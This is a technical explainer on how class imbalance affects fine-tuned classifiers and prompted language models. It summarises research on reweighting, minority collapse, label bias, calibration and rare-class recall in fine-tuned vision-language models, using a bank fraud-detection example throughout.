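Plain reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare example, for instance by 99 for the bank's fraud reports, so that both classes count equally. This changes the result as long as the classifier still makes errors on the training data, because the weights affect which errors remain. A flexible network can often fit all its training data, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift from one class to the other.

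Once a classifier separates the training examples, further training lowers the loss by making all the logits larger. An example with a large logit margin M adds about e^(−M) to the loss. Giving that example a weight of 99 has the same effect as reducing M by log 99, or 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 100. In the limit, the classifier approaches the max-margin boundary, which does not depend on the class weights. Cao and colleagues point this out for classifiers with little or no regularisation, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of the effect.

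*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), by Byrd and Lipton, tested importance weights in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1 on several tasks and network types. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the networks eventually behaved as if they had been trained without them. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect, probably because it stops the logits from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also partly helps.

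The strength of a reweighting correction therefore depends on when training stops and how strong the regularisation is, neither of which is related to class frequency. Reweighting can still help in practice. In Cao's experiment on the skewed IMDb data, it reduced the error on negative reviews from 70.8% to 42.1%.

Subtracting a fixed amount from a logit has the same weakness in principle, because any constant eventually becomes negligible as the logits grow. Cao and colleagues limited that growth by scaling the features and the output layer's weights to length one. Margin rebalancing, as Lyu and colleagues define it, avoids the problem by fixing the ratio of the margins, which still matters when all the logits grow together.

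### When rare classes merge

Fine-tuning a whole network also lets class frequency affect which features it learns. In a dataset with seven classes of 5,000 images and three classes of 5, telling the three rare classes apart can improve only 15 of the 35,015 terms in the loss.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues studied what happens to the output layer when frequent classes dominate the loss in this way. The layer has a weight vector for each class, and an input's logit for a class is the dot product of that vector and the input's features. To make the problem solvable, they replaced the rest of the network with feature vectors that can vary freely within a limit on their average squared length. A similar limit on the weight vectors stands in for weight decay, the usual way of penalising large weights.

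With equal class sizes, the best solution spreads the weight vectors as far apart as possible. With one group of frequent classes and one of rare classes, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together as the imbalance grows. Beyond a certain imbalance ratio they coincide, and the network gives every rare class the same probability for any given input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. A collapsed classifier at the bank might recognise that a message belongs to one of the 25 small topics but be unable to tell which. This collapse cannot happen in a task with only one rare class.

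The prediction held in image classifiers that the researchers trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In the most telling experiment, they kept the rare classes at 5 or 6 images each and increased the frequent classes from that size to 1,000 times as many. The extra images of the frequent classes reduced the network's accuracy on the rare classes.

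Oversampling, which repeats the rare examples, pushed the weight vectors apart again. On FashionMNIST with an imbalance ratio of 1,000, a VGG11 network had 15% to 20% accuracy on the rare classes, depending on how many classes were rare. The best oversampling rate raised this to between 31% and 57%. Repeating each rare image 1,000 times, which equalises the classes, was never the best rate. Cao and colleagues similarly found that a network trained with resampling overfitted its rare examples. Repeating an example increases its weight in training but adds no new information about its class.

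Full collapse may require a more extreme imbalance than most datasets have. ResNet-18 needed a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 with seven frequent classes. Fang and colleagues proved the collapse only in the limit of an infinite ratio, and found the finite threshold numerically. But the rare classes' vectors start to draw together well before the threshold, which makes those classes harder to distinguish. Stronger weight decay lowers the threshold. Weight decay usually amounts to L2 regularisation, so the penalty that helps reweighting keep its effect can also cause collapse at a lower ratio.

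Frequent classes can still dominate training that starts from a pretrained model. *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for prompt tuning of CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. Despite its name, prompt tuning is a form of training, which uses labelled examples to learn a few extra input vectors and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Guo and colleagues report that it is especially sensitive to imbalance because it adjusts so few parameters.

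Their method pushes the vectors of similar classes apart while keeping the broader groups of related classes that CLIP learned in pretraining. With 16 images in the largest class and about one in the smallest, it raised the average score across 11 datasets from 70.0 to 72.5. The score covers both the classes used in training and classes left out of it, so it does not measure performance on the rare classes alone. The unmodified baseline scored only 0.4 points higher when the smallest class had four images, which suggests that the imbalance barely affects this score.

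### Features or output layer

If imbalance ruins the features, a new output layer should not help much. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They first trained the whole network in the ordinary way, with every image equally likely to appear, then froze the features and trained a new output layer with every class equally likely to appear.

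Kang and colleagues trained a network with ordinary sampling, then retrained only its output layer with balanced sampling. On ImageNet-LT, this raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images from 7.7% to 27.4%, while accuracy on classes with more than 100 images fell from 65.9% to 61.8%. Sampling all classes equally from the start raised accuracy on the rare classes to only 15.5%. Retraining the whole network in the second stage, instead of only the output layer, gave an overall accuracy of 46.3% rather than 49.5%. They concluded that ordinary sampling produces the best features and that most of the harm from imbalance occurs in the output layer. Cao and colleagues also found that ordinary training produced better features before the final training stage, so they defer reweighting until that stage.

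Kang and colleagues also noticed that classes with more images had longer weight vectors in the output layer, which gave them a larger share of the feature space. Their simplest correction divides each vector by a power of its own length and requires no further training. The effects on three datasets, in accuracy before and after rescaling, were:

| Dataset | More than 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Fewer than 20 images |
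|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 65.9% → 59.1% | 37.5% → 46.9% | 7.7% → 30.7% |
| Places-LT | 45.7% → 37.8% | 27.3% → 40.7% | 8.2% → 31.8% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.7% → 71.1% | 66.9% → 68.9% | 61.7% → 69.3% |

The Places-LT experiment is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, because its network was pretrained on the full, balanced ImageNet dataset. The gap between frequent and rare classes shrank from 37.5 points to 6. On ImageNet-LT, where the network was not pretrained, a gap of 28 points remained. Good features from pretraining are one possible reason for the difference, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and on iNaturalist the gap almost vanished without pretraining.

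Later work qualifies the conclusion that ordinary sampling gives the best features. Zhang and colleagues describe feature extraction itself as biased towards frequent classes in deep networks trained on long-tailed image data. They also cite evidence that class-balanced sampling can produce good features when image content is closely related to the labels, but that ordinary sampling is better when it is not. Repeating a few images of a rare class with irrelevant backgrounds would give a network many chances to learn the backgrounds.

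## How a prompted language model chooses a label, and its own biases

A language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a text. To use one as a classifier, the bank writes a prompt that describes the two labels, adds the customer's message and stops where the answer should begin. A program then looks up how probable each label's name is as the next word. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, classified texts this way with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Suppose "fraud" gets a probability of 0.30, "ordinary" gets 0.10, and other words such as "This" share the remaining 0.60. The program ignores the other words, rescales the two labels to 0.75 and 0.25, and returns "fraud".

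Bayes' theorem splits the label's score in the same way as a fine-tuned classifier's logit:

log P(label | prompt, x) = log P(x | label, prompt) + log P(label | prompt) + c(x)

In the fine-tuned classifier, the middle term is the logarithm of the class's training frequency. In the prompted model, it is the logarithm of the label's average probability over all the messages the model is likely to generate after such a prompt. That average depends on the model's earlier training and on the wording of the prompt. The bank's 990 ordinary messages and 10 fraud reports don't affect it, because they aren't used to update the model's weights.

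Prompting has a proposed advantage for rare classes because the prompt can define a fraud report as fully as an ordinary message, and the model's pretraining text contains far more descriptions of fraud than the bank's ten examples. The advantage shrinks if the concept is also scarce in the pretraining text.

The words of a label carry much of the class's meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave eight models one to eight labelled examples on eight classification tasks, and in one condition systematically swapped the labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct examples raised accuracy and swapped ones lowered it, but the model never adopted the reversed meanings. This may apply only to small models, since *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger models did follow contradictory labels.

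### What the missing base rate costs

Of the 10,000 messages, 119 mention an unrecognised payment. A prompted model with an even implied prior would flag all 119 and make 99 errors on them, whereas a classifier that has learned the 1% prior makes 20. If new messages have the same mix as the training data, the even prior makes the prompted model less accurate.

The error matters more when the model's labels are treated as the truth. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated hospitals that use a language model to label patient reports and then test a diagnostic system against those labels. When the disease was rare, the labeller's false positives made the diagnostic system's recall look much too low. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the labeller is right about 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy. It labels 95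 sick and 495 healthy patients as positive. A diagnostic system that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients would flag about 135 of these 590, so its recall would appear to be 23% instead of 90%.

The bank could state in the prompt that 1% of messages are fraud reports. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler case, in which models predicted the flips of a biased coin. The models often started with a bias, and example flips influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. With enough example flips, their predictions moved roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Classifying messages is a different task, but the result suggests that stating the base rate may affect predictions less than the labels of the examples in the prompt.

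### Learning from context and learning from weights

Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), whereas ordinary training stores information in the weights (in-weights learning). The difference matters for rare classes because a model that can learn a class from its prompt does not need to have seen it often in training.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which training data produce each kind. They trained small transformers, the network type behind today's language models, on Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing for the network to label. Each character kept the same numerical label throughout training, so the network could memorise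 it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the eight labelled drawings, so the network could instead copy the label from there.

Two tests measured in-context and in-weights learning separately. The in-context test showed the model four drawings of each of two characters that had never occurred in training. Their labels were arbitrary, so the model could find the answer only in the context. The in-weights test left the character out of the context, so the model had to remember its label from training. Burstier training sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect.

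Up to this point every character had been equally common, and no network was good at both tests. Chan and colleagues then skewed the distribution, making the frequency of the character of rank r proportional to 1/r^α. They used 12,800 classes, made by rotating and flipping the original characters. With α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the networks learned only from context. With α = 1, roughly the skew of words in natural language, the same network memorised the ten most common classes and still learned new ones from context. At higher values of α, in-context learning faded. The networks did not memorise the rare classes at any value of α.

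The networks also memorised no classes without skew (α = 0), so skew did not cause their failure on rare classes. Skew made a few classes common enough to memorise, and Chan and colleagues presume that the long tail of rare classes kept the networks learning from context. Theory also suggests that rarity need not prevent in-context learning. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) analysed a simplified transformer in which one input feature dominates the training data and the others are rare. The transformer eventually predicts as accurately for the rare features as for the dominant one, but needs longer training to do so.

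Later toy models show that the balance between the two kinds of learning can shift. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a small network trained on synthetic data gradually lost in-context learning with 4 to 16 classes, but largely kept it with 512 or 2,048. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning persisted when the item to classify exactly matched one in the context. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Whether the networks memorised the set or generalised beyond it depended on the number of processes.

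Toy experiments can show that a mechanism exists and which data produce it, because the researchers control every training example. They cannot show how much a large language model relies on that mechanism when it labels bank messages. Chan and colleagues note that the best skew may differ in other training setups, and they list next-word prediction as an open case. Their labels were arbitrary numbers, whereas "fraud" has a meaning before any example appears. Their in-context test always supplied four examples of each class. A zero-shot prompt supplies none, so the model has to recognise fraud from what is in its weights, and the toy networks failed on rare classes when they had to do this.

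### Priors of the model's own

A prompted model has no access to the task's label counts, but it may still give certain labels higher probability regardless of the input, which is called label bias. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the text to classify with "N/A". With one example of each class in a film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input, whereas an unbiased classifier would give 50%.

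Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability it gets for an input without content:

score(label) = P(label | prompt, x) / P(label | prompt, "N/A")

Suppose a model gives a review 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", and gives an empty input 0.618 and 0.382. Contextual calibration divides the review's scores by the empty input's scores, which gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the label changes to "Negative". Logit adjustment makes the same correction but estimates the prior from the training counts. Contextual calibration aims for an even prior, so the bank could then multiply the scores by 0.01 and 0.99 to restore the true base rate.

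On DBpedia, a task with 14 topics, calibration raised the zero-shot accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 22.0% to 59.7%. On a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, accuracy stayed at 57.8%. For one film-review prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model would have classified 94% of reviews correctly if the threshold for "Positive" had been 0.68 instead of 0.5. The model ranked the reviews well but used the wrong threshold, much like a classifier trained on imbalanced data.

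Zhao and colleagues traced the shift to three causes:

- **Majority-label bias** is a preference for labels that occur often among the prompt's examples.
- **Recency bias** is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, so here recency outweighed the majority.
- **Common-token bias** is a preference for label names that are common in the pretraining text. On DBpedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the classes were equally common. The correlation between how often a label's name appears in text and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

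Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found that the predictions of Qwen2.5, a newer family of models from Alibaba, shifted away from the most recent labels, the opposite of recency bias. They also found that an example moved the class prior further when the model had given that example's label a low probability. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested film-review prompts with every unbalanced mix of four examples and found less majority-label bias in larger and instruction-tuned models.

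A prompted model's accuracy can differ widely between classes even when the classes are balanced. According to *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025), a prompted Llama 2 13B labeled 88% of DBpedia items correctly overall but only 28% of those in the class "Nature".

### Long names and unfortunate words

The names "fraud" and "ordinary" are short, but real label sets contain longer names such as "card delivery estimate". A model computes a name's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call this label length bias.

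If a label's score is the product of its token probabilities, a three-token label with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.16 and loses to a one-token label with 0.18. The usual remedy is to take the nth root of the product for a label with n tokens, which raises the long label's score to 0.55, well above the short one's. This overcorrects, because the later tokens are easy to predict once the first has appeared. After "Business &", for example, the word "Finance" is nearly certain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore divide the root by the same label's root for inputs without content. If those values are 0.50 for the long label and 0.15 for the short one, the scores become 1.09 and 1.20, and the short label wins.

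They tested this on eight datasets, with five random examples in each prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average macro-F1 rose from 54.2 with raw products to 63.5. The largest gain was on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts labeled by topic, from 41.0 to 67.7. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions labeled with 77 types, macro-F1 rose from 37.8 to 59.5. On news articles with four simple labels, it fell from 83.8 to 78.0. Contextual calibration of the raw products, without the root, overcompensated for length and averaged 15.4.

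Length bias does not depend on how common a class is in the task. But small, specialised classes may well need longer names than broad ones, in which case the bias would mainly affect the rare classes.

The choice of label words can matter even more than their length. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied two ordinary language models and three diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They tested 20 pairs of label words, with 4 to 30 examples per prompt. For the ten pairs of opposites, the example film reviews stayed the same and only the two label words changed.

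All five models showed label collapse, in which a model gives the same label almost regardless of the input. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, they answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for all five. Even with "positive" and "negative", the natural labels for reviews, four of the five models answered "positive" for about 90% of reviews after eight examples that alternated between the two labels, so balanced examples do not guarantee balanced answers. Accuracy on a balanced test set can hide the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

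In 33 of the 45 collapsed combinations of model and word pair, the model already favored the same word before it had seen any examples. Word frequency in general text predicted the direction in only 7 of the 14 cases where one word was much more common than the other. This is a weaker relationship than the correlation in GPT-3, although the two studies tested different labels and models.

Contextual calibration, which estimates a model's prior from an empty input, repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed conditions, so that estimate is often poor. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average score of the test batch, restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. It worked because the test sets had equal numbers of each class. The bank's 10,000 messages are almost all ordinary, so their average score would be almost exactly that of an ordinary message, and subtracting it would flag about half of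 the ordinary messages as fraud.

### How examples tilt the answers

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, varied the share of positive examples in prompts for recognising malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, while keeping the total number of examples constant. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on both tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on skin lesions because it declined to classify too many of the X-rays. The share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. These models are several generations old, but the effect clearly persisted in models released after GPT-3.

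The models also picked up a base rate for each group of patients. When malignant examples in the prompt were more common for one skin tone than another, predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points. For X-rays of men and women, the difference was closer to 10 points, perhaps because the models were worse at identifying sex from an X-ray than at judging skin tone. An unbalanced prompt can teach a model a base rate that depends on the input, as unbalanced training data can.

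Xu and colleagues advise matching the base rate in the examples to the rate expected in use. That is sound for a clinic that wants accurate predictions overall, but it may lower the score if each class should count equally, as in macro-F1. Some researchers balance the examples to rule out the effect of the base rate, as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) did when it measured how much examples help.

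The tilt is sometimes asymmetrical. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a Llama 3.1 8B model as a judge, a model that decides whether another model's answers are acceptable. It assessed 200 answers to questions about videos in each of two datasets, and only the four examples in its prompt changed. Two people had labelled the same answers, and another model decided when they disagreed.

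| Examples accepted : rejected | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 : 2 (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Example sets with mostly accepted answers raised the judge's acceptance rate by 20 to 30 points, while sets with mostly rejected answers had almost no effect. On NExT-QA, the set with three accepted examples led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, and that rejected examples must first offset this bias. This is hard to reconcile with the results for balanced sets, where the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The increase was also measured with only one set of examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others. A comparison with one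 example per prompt supports the direction of the effect, since scores with an accepted example were 5 points higher on one dataset and 7 on the other than scores with a rejected one.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained one example, that example's label affected most models' results, and on one dataset Microsoft's Phi-4 gave every item the same label.

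### Unbalanced prompts and unbalanced fine-tuning

In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning a model on 16 labelled examples with putting the same examples in its prompt, and varied how unevenly the examples covered the classes. At the most unbalanced level, the rarest class had only 7% to 10% as many examples as the most frequent one, so a two-class task could have 15 examples of one class and one of the other. They concluded that imbalance matters little to prompted models. For GPT-J, the largest model tested, the average macro-F1 over six tasks fell from 49.9 to 35.3 with fine-tuning but only from 50.6 to 45.9 with prompting.

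That average hides a difference between tasks. GPT-J's macro-F1 at the mildest and the most severe imbalance was:

| Tasks | Fine-tuned on the examples | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 52.4 → 34.3 | 52.5 → 53.5 |
| Three to six classes | 47.4 → 36.3 | 48.7 → 38.2 |

With three or more classes, the prompted model lost 10.5 points and the fine-tuned one 11.1, so nearly all of the prompted model's advantage comes from the two-class tasks. On those tasks, the fine-tuned model's final score is close to 33, the score for giving every item the same label when the classes are equally common. The prompted model did not fall that far, but random guessing scores about 50 on such a task, so its score had little room to fall. Fine-tuning on 16 examples is also an unusually hard test, because the method normally gets thousands.

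Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, found a similar loss of accuracy on four tasks with at least four classes each. They drew the prompt examples from pools with different imbalance ratios and tested on balanced data. With 16 random examples per prompt, accuracy was 50.7% at a ratio of 1 and 39.9% at a ratio of 100. Choosing the examples most similar to each test item gave higher accuracy, but it also fell, from 59.9% to 48.7%. For news articles, accuracy fell mainly on the rare classes. Adding more examples to the prompt did not help.

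Two problems probably contribute. At a ratio of 100, the rarest class makes up at most 1% of the pool, so a random set of 16 examples contains none of it at least 85% of the time. Gao and colleagues also compared the topics in the pool with those in the test data and confirmed that the few rare-class examples in the pool represent their class poorly. When they picked equal numbers from each class, accuracy at a ratio of 100 fell from 45.1% to 42.5%, because the prompt then contained fewer examples similar to the test item.

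Like unbalanced training data in a fine-tuned classifier, an unbalanced set of examples in a prompt therefore shifts the class prior, usually towards the frequent label, and gives the model little information about the rare class. The size of the shift is harder to predict in a prompted model. In a fine-tuned classifier, the shift towards a frequent class is roughly the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. In a prompt, it also depends on the order of the examples, the label words and the model's own prior, and three "accepted" examples out of four can shift predictions far more than three "rejected" ones.

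The shift also goes away when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can leave the features of several rare classes hard to tell apart, and undoing that requires more training. The bank can correct an unbalanced prompt by editing it, or leave out the examples and rely on the label's definition.

Fine-tuning is much better than prompting at learning a true base rate. If 1% of messages are fraud reports, a training set of 10,000 labelled messages can reflect that rate, but in a prompt with 16 examples the rate can only be 0%, about 6% or higher. A prompt would need about 100 examples to include a single fraud report at the true rate, and long prompts have drawbacks. Tang and colleagues tested prompts with up to 160 examples for classifying software requirements. On the larger of their two datasets, the scores of GPT-4o and three other models peaked at roughly 5 to 20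 examples and then slowly declined.

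## Experiments that change only the degree of imbalance

Rare classes in naturally collected data usually differ from frequent ones in more than their number of examples. A rare bird may be harder to photograph, and a rare type of complaint may have a vaguer definition. To separate the effect of imbalance from the effects of these other differences, an experimenter can take a dataset with plenty of examples of every class, discard examples from some classes, and fine-tune the same model at several degrees of imbalance.

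*Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, by Ben Baruch and colleagues at Amazon, varies only the degree of imbalance, using vision-language models. These models can classify images from a written prompt without fine-tuning, so the researchers could compare a fine-tuned model with its own zero-shot performance. Comparing a fine-tuned BERT with a prompted GPT-4 instead mixes the effect of fine-tuning with differences in size and pretraining.

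### Ten frequent classes and ten rare ones

Ben Baruch and colleagues took 20 classes from each of six image collections: Food-101 (dishes), CUB-200 (birds), FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Dogs, PlantNet-300K (plants) and ImageNet. In each set, ten classes were frequent and ten were rare. Most classes came in look-alike pairs, one frequent and one rare, such as the European fire salamander (frequent) and the spotted salamander (rare) in the ImageNet set. The food set had 750 training images per frequent class and 5 per rare class. The corresponding numbers were 29 and 1 in the bird set, 60 and 2 in the aircraft set, and 100 and 2 in the dog set.

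The six models were Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in three sizes, the older Qwen2.5-VL, Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL-3.5. Each prompt listed the 20 class names, and fine-tuning taught the model to write the right one. To classify a test image, the researchers took the name with the highest probability. They trained the whole language part of each model but froze the part that reads images. The image features therefore stayed the same as in the zero-shot model, and any loss of accuracy came from how the language part used them.

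### Below the starting point

The researchers tracked the smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, over six passes through the training data. On the fine-grained datasets, where all the classes are of one kind, accuracy on the frequent classes rose to nearly 100% within the first pass. Accuracy on the rare classes fell below the zero-shot level and stayed there. The drop was larger when the rare classes had fewer images.

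Here the model could already recognise many of the rare classes, and training on a few images of them alongside many images of their look-alikes made it worse. The overfitting theory describes a different loss, in which a classifier starts with no knowledge of either class and learns the rare one badly.

The table gives average recall for the same model. "All" is the mean over the 20 classes, so each class counts equally. Oversampling repeated the rare images until each rare class had as many images as each frequent class.

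| Dataset | Zero-shot, all | Fine-tuned, all | Fine-tuned, rare | Oversampled, all | Oversampled, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 86.4% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 59.7% | 66.2% | 40.8% | 74.1% | 57.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 60.8% | 64.8% | 35.5% | 67.1% | 41.7% |
| Stanford Dogs | 66.5% | 76.4% | 57.0% | 77.7% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet | 66.6% | 68.6% | 45.3% | 70.2% | 48.5% |
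| PlantNet-300K | 47.6% | 52.9% | 9.8% | 57.2% | 19.2% |

Fine-tuning raised overall recall on five of the six datasets, because the frequent classes gained more than the rare ones lost. Recall reached 91.5% on frequent birds and 94.1% on frequent aircraft. On Food-101, overall recall fell by 4.5 points. The zero-shot model already did well on food, so the frequent classes had little room to improve. Its overall recall was 86.4%, so its recall on the rare dishes must have been at least 72.8%, even if it recognised every frequent dish. Fine-tuning lowered recall on the rare dishes to 65.7%.

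A user who wants the most correct answers overall would often still choose the fine-tuned model. If test images arrived in the same proportions as the food training set, more than 99% would show frequent dishes, and the fine-tuned model gets 98% of those right. The prompted model has the advantage when rare classes count as much as frequent ones.

Oversampling recovered part of the loss, raising recall on the rare classes by 3 to 17 points and lowering it on the frequent ones by at most 1.6 points in the four datasets with a breakdown. Rare-class recall rose most on birds, although each rare class had only one photograph, which the model now saw 29 times per pass. But the fine-tuned model's overall recall on food was still 2.5 points below the zero-shot model's, and it still missed four in five rare plants. Random oversampling was the only standard correction in the study, so the results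 don't show how much a change to the loss function or the logits would have recovered.

Larger models did not reliably have higher recall on rare classes. From the smallest to the largest of the three Qwen3-VL models, recall on rare birds rose from 40.8% to 49.5% to 54.4%, but recall on rare dishes fell from 65.7% to 65.4% to 61.0%. All six models are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. The comparison of rare-class accuracy with the zero-shot level used only the smallest Qwen3-VL.

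The choice of classes probably makes these losses larger than in an average dataset. The researchers deliberately chose similar classes because imbalance does the most damage when a rare class resembles a frequent one.

### The ratio, the count and the look-alikes

In a separate experiment, Ben Baruch and colleagues sorted the 20 classes of each dataset into ten look-alike pairs and made one class in each pair rare. They removed images from the rare classes step by step and left the frequent classes unchanged. Recall on the rare classes fell steadily as the imbalance ratio grew on all six datasets. It had collapsed by a ratio of roughly 30:1 on birds and aircraft, while on food most of it remained beyond 100:1.

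The datasets differ in size, so the same ratio leaves different numbers of training images. At 30:1, a rare bird class has one image and a rare aircraft class has two, but a rare dish class has 25. Rare dishes drop to one image each only at 750:1, and by then performance on the food dataset had also fallen. At that ratio, a change of prompt (described in the next part) raised recall on the rare dishes by 31.4 points, so recall under the original prompt was at most 69%.

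The total number of examples, the number of rare examples and the ratio between the classes are linked, so changing the ratio also changes at least one of the other two. This study fixed the number of frequent images. Going from equal classes to one image per rare class cuts the bird training set from 580 images to 300, a modest change compared with the 29-fold cut in rare images. In their experiment on minority collapse, Fang and colleagues instead fixed the number of rare images and added frequent ones, and accuracy on the rare classes still fell. Both a small number of rare images and a high ratio therefore seem to lower accuracy on the rare classes.

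To test the effect of similarity, the researchers kept the 20 classes and the number of rare images fixed but changed which classes were rare. A separate image model, SigLIP2, scored how closely each rare class resembled its nearest frequent class. Across six splits, recall on the rare classes was lower, with few exceptions, when they more closely resembled the frequent ones. The average similarity score ranged from 0.741 to 0.849 for birds and from 0.667 to 0.733 for food. Even the highest-scoring food split was below the lowest-scoring bird split, which is another reason why food held up longer.

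Similarity between classes matters because a classifier's bias toward a frequent class changes the label only when the evidence is weak. A photograph of guacamole or a pug leaves little doubt. But two kinds of gull, or a Boeing 737-300 and a 737-500, differ in a detail that the bias can outweigh.

### Recovering rare classes with a different prompt

The researchers wrote seven prompts for each dataset. One listed only the class names. The other six added short descriptions of either all 20 classes or only the rare ones, in one of three styles. The descriptions gave a class's appearance, the feature that separates it from its look-alike, or attributes such as size and colour. The researchers fine-tuned one model with each prompt, then tested each model with all seven.

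The usual advice is to use the same prompt in training and in use. For the rare classes this was usually a poor choice when the prompt contained descriptions. One model trained on food with contrasting descriptions of the rare dishes had a recall of 70% on those dishes with its own prompt and 82% with another. The averages over all descriptive training prompts were:

| Dataset | Rare recall, same prompt | Average change with another prompt | Change with the best other prompt | Average change on frequent classes |
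|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 65.7% | +6.0 | +10.0 | −0.2 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 40.8% | +5.5 | +18.7 | −6.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 35.5% | +5.5 | +10.6 | −3.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 57.0% | +2.5 | +6.1 | −4.7 |

The average gain on rare classes was positive for all six models on all four datasets. On birds and dogs, though, the frequent classes lost more than the rare ones gained, so a random switch slightly lowered overall recall. The paper states that switching prompts beats the zero-shot model's overall recall on every dataset, but in its own figures for food, recall averaged 84.8% after a switch, compared with 86.4% for the zero-shot model. The average matched the zero-shot model, at 86.5%, only when oversampling was added.

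The gains from the best other prompt are optimistic because they rely on knowing the test results. In a more realistic test, the researchers used five labelled images of each rare class to choose the prompt. Overall recall then rose from 66.2% to 71.0% on birds and from 81.9% to 86.3% on food. But the bird model had trained on only one image per rare class, so choosing its prompt took five times as many labelled images of those classes as training did. The study does not test the obvious alternative of training on those images. Averaging the model's scores over several prompts needs no extra labels, and it raised rare recall by 4 to 7 points while hurting the frequent classes roughly half as much.

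Changing the wording alone did not meaningfully improve rare recall. Switching between six prompts that listed the same names in different formats, without descriptions, changed it by between −4.1 and +0.2 points. The researchers' explanation is that training ties the preference for frequent classes to the particular descriptions in the prompt, so different descriptions trigger it less strongly. If so, a fine-tuned language model's preference for frequent classes resembles the label bias of a prompted model, which also shifts with the prompt, more than it resembles a fixed constant in an output layer.

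### Suppressed or erased

The prompt result is relevant to whether fine-tuning suppresses or erases a model's knowledge of a rare class. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but the model no longer uses it in its normal answers. A change of prompt or threshold can restore it. No prompt or measurement can recover erased knowledge, so restoring it requires new training data.

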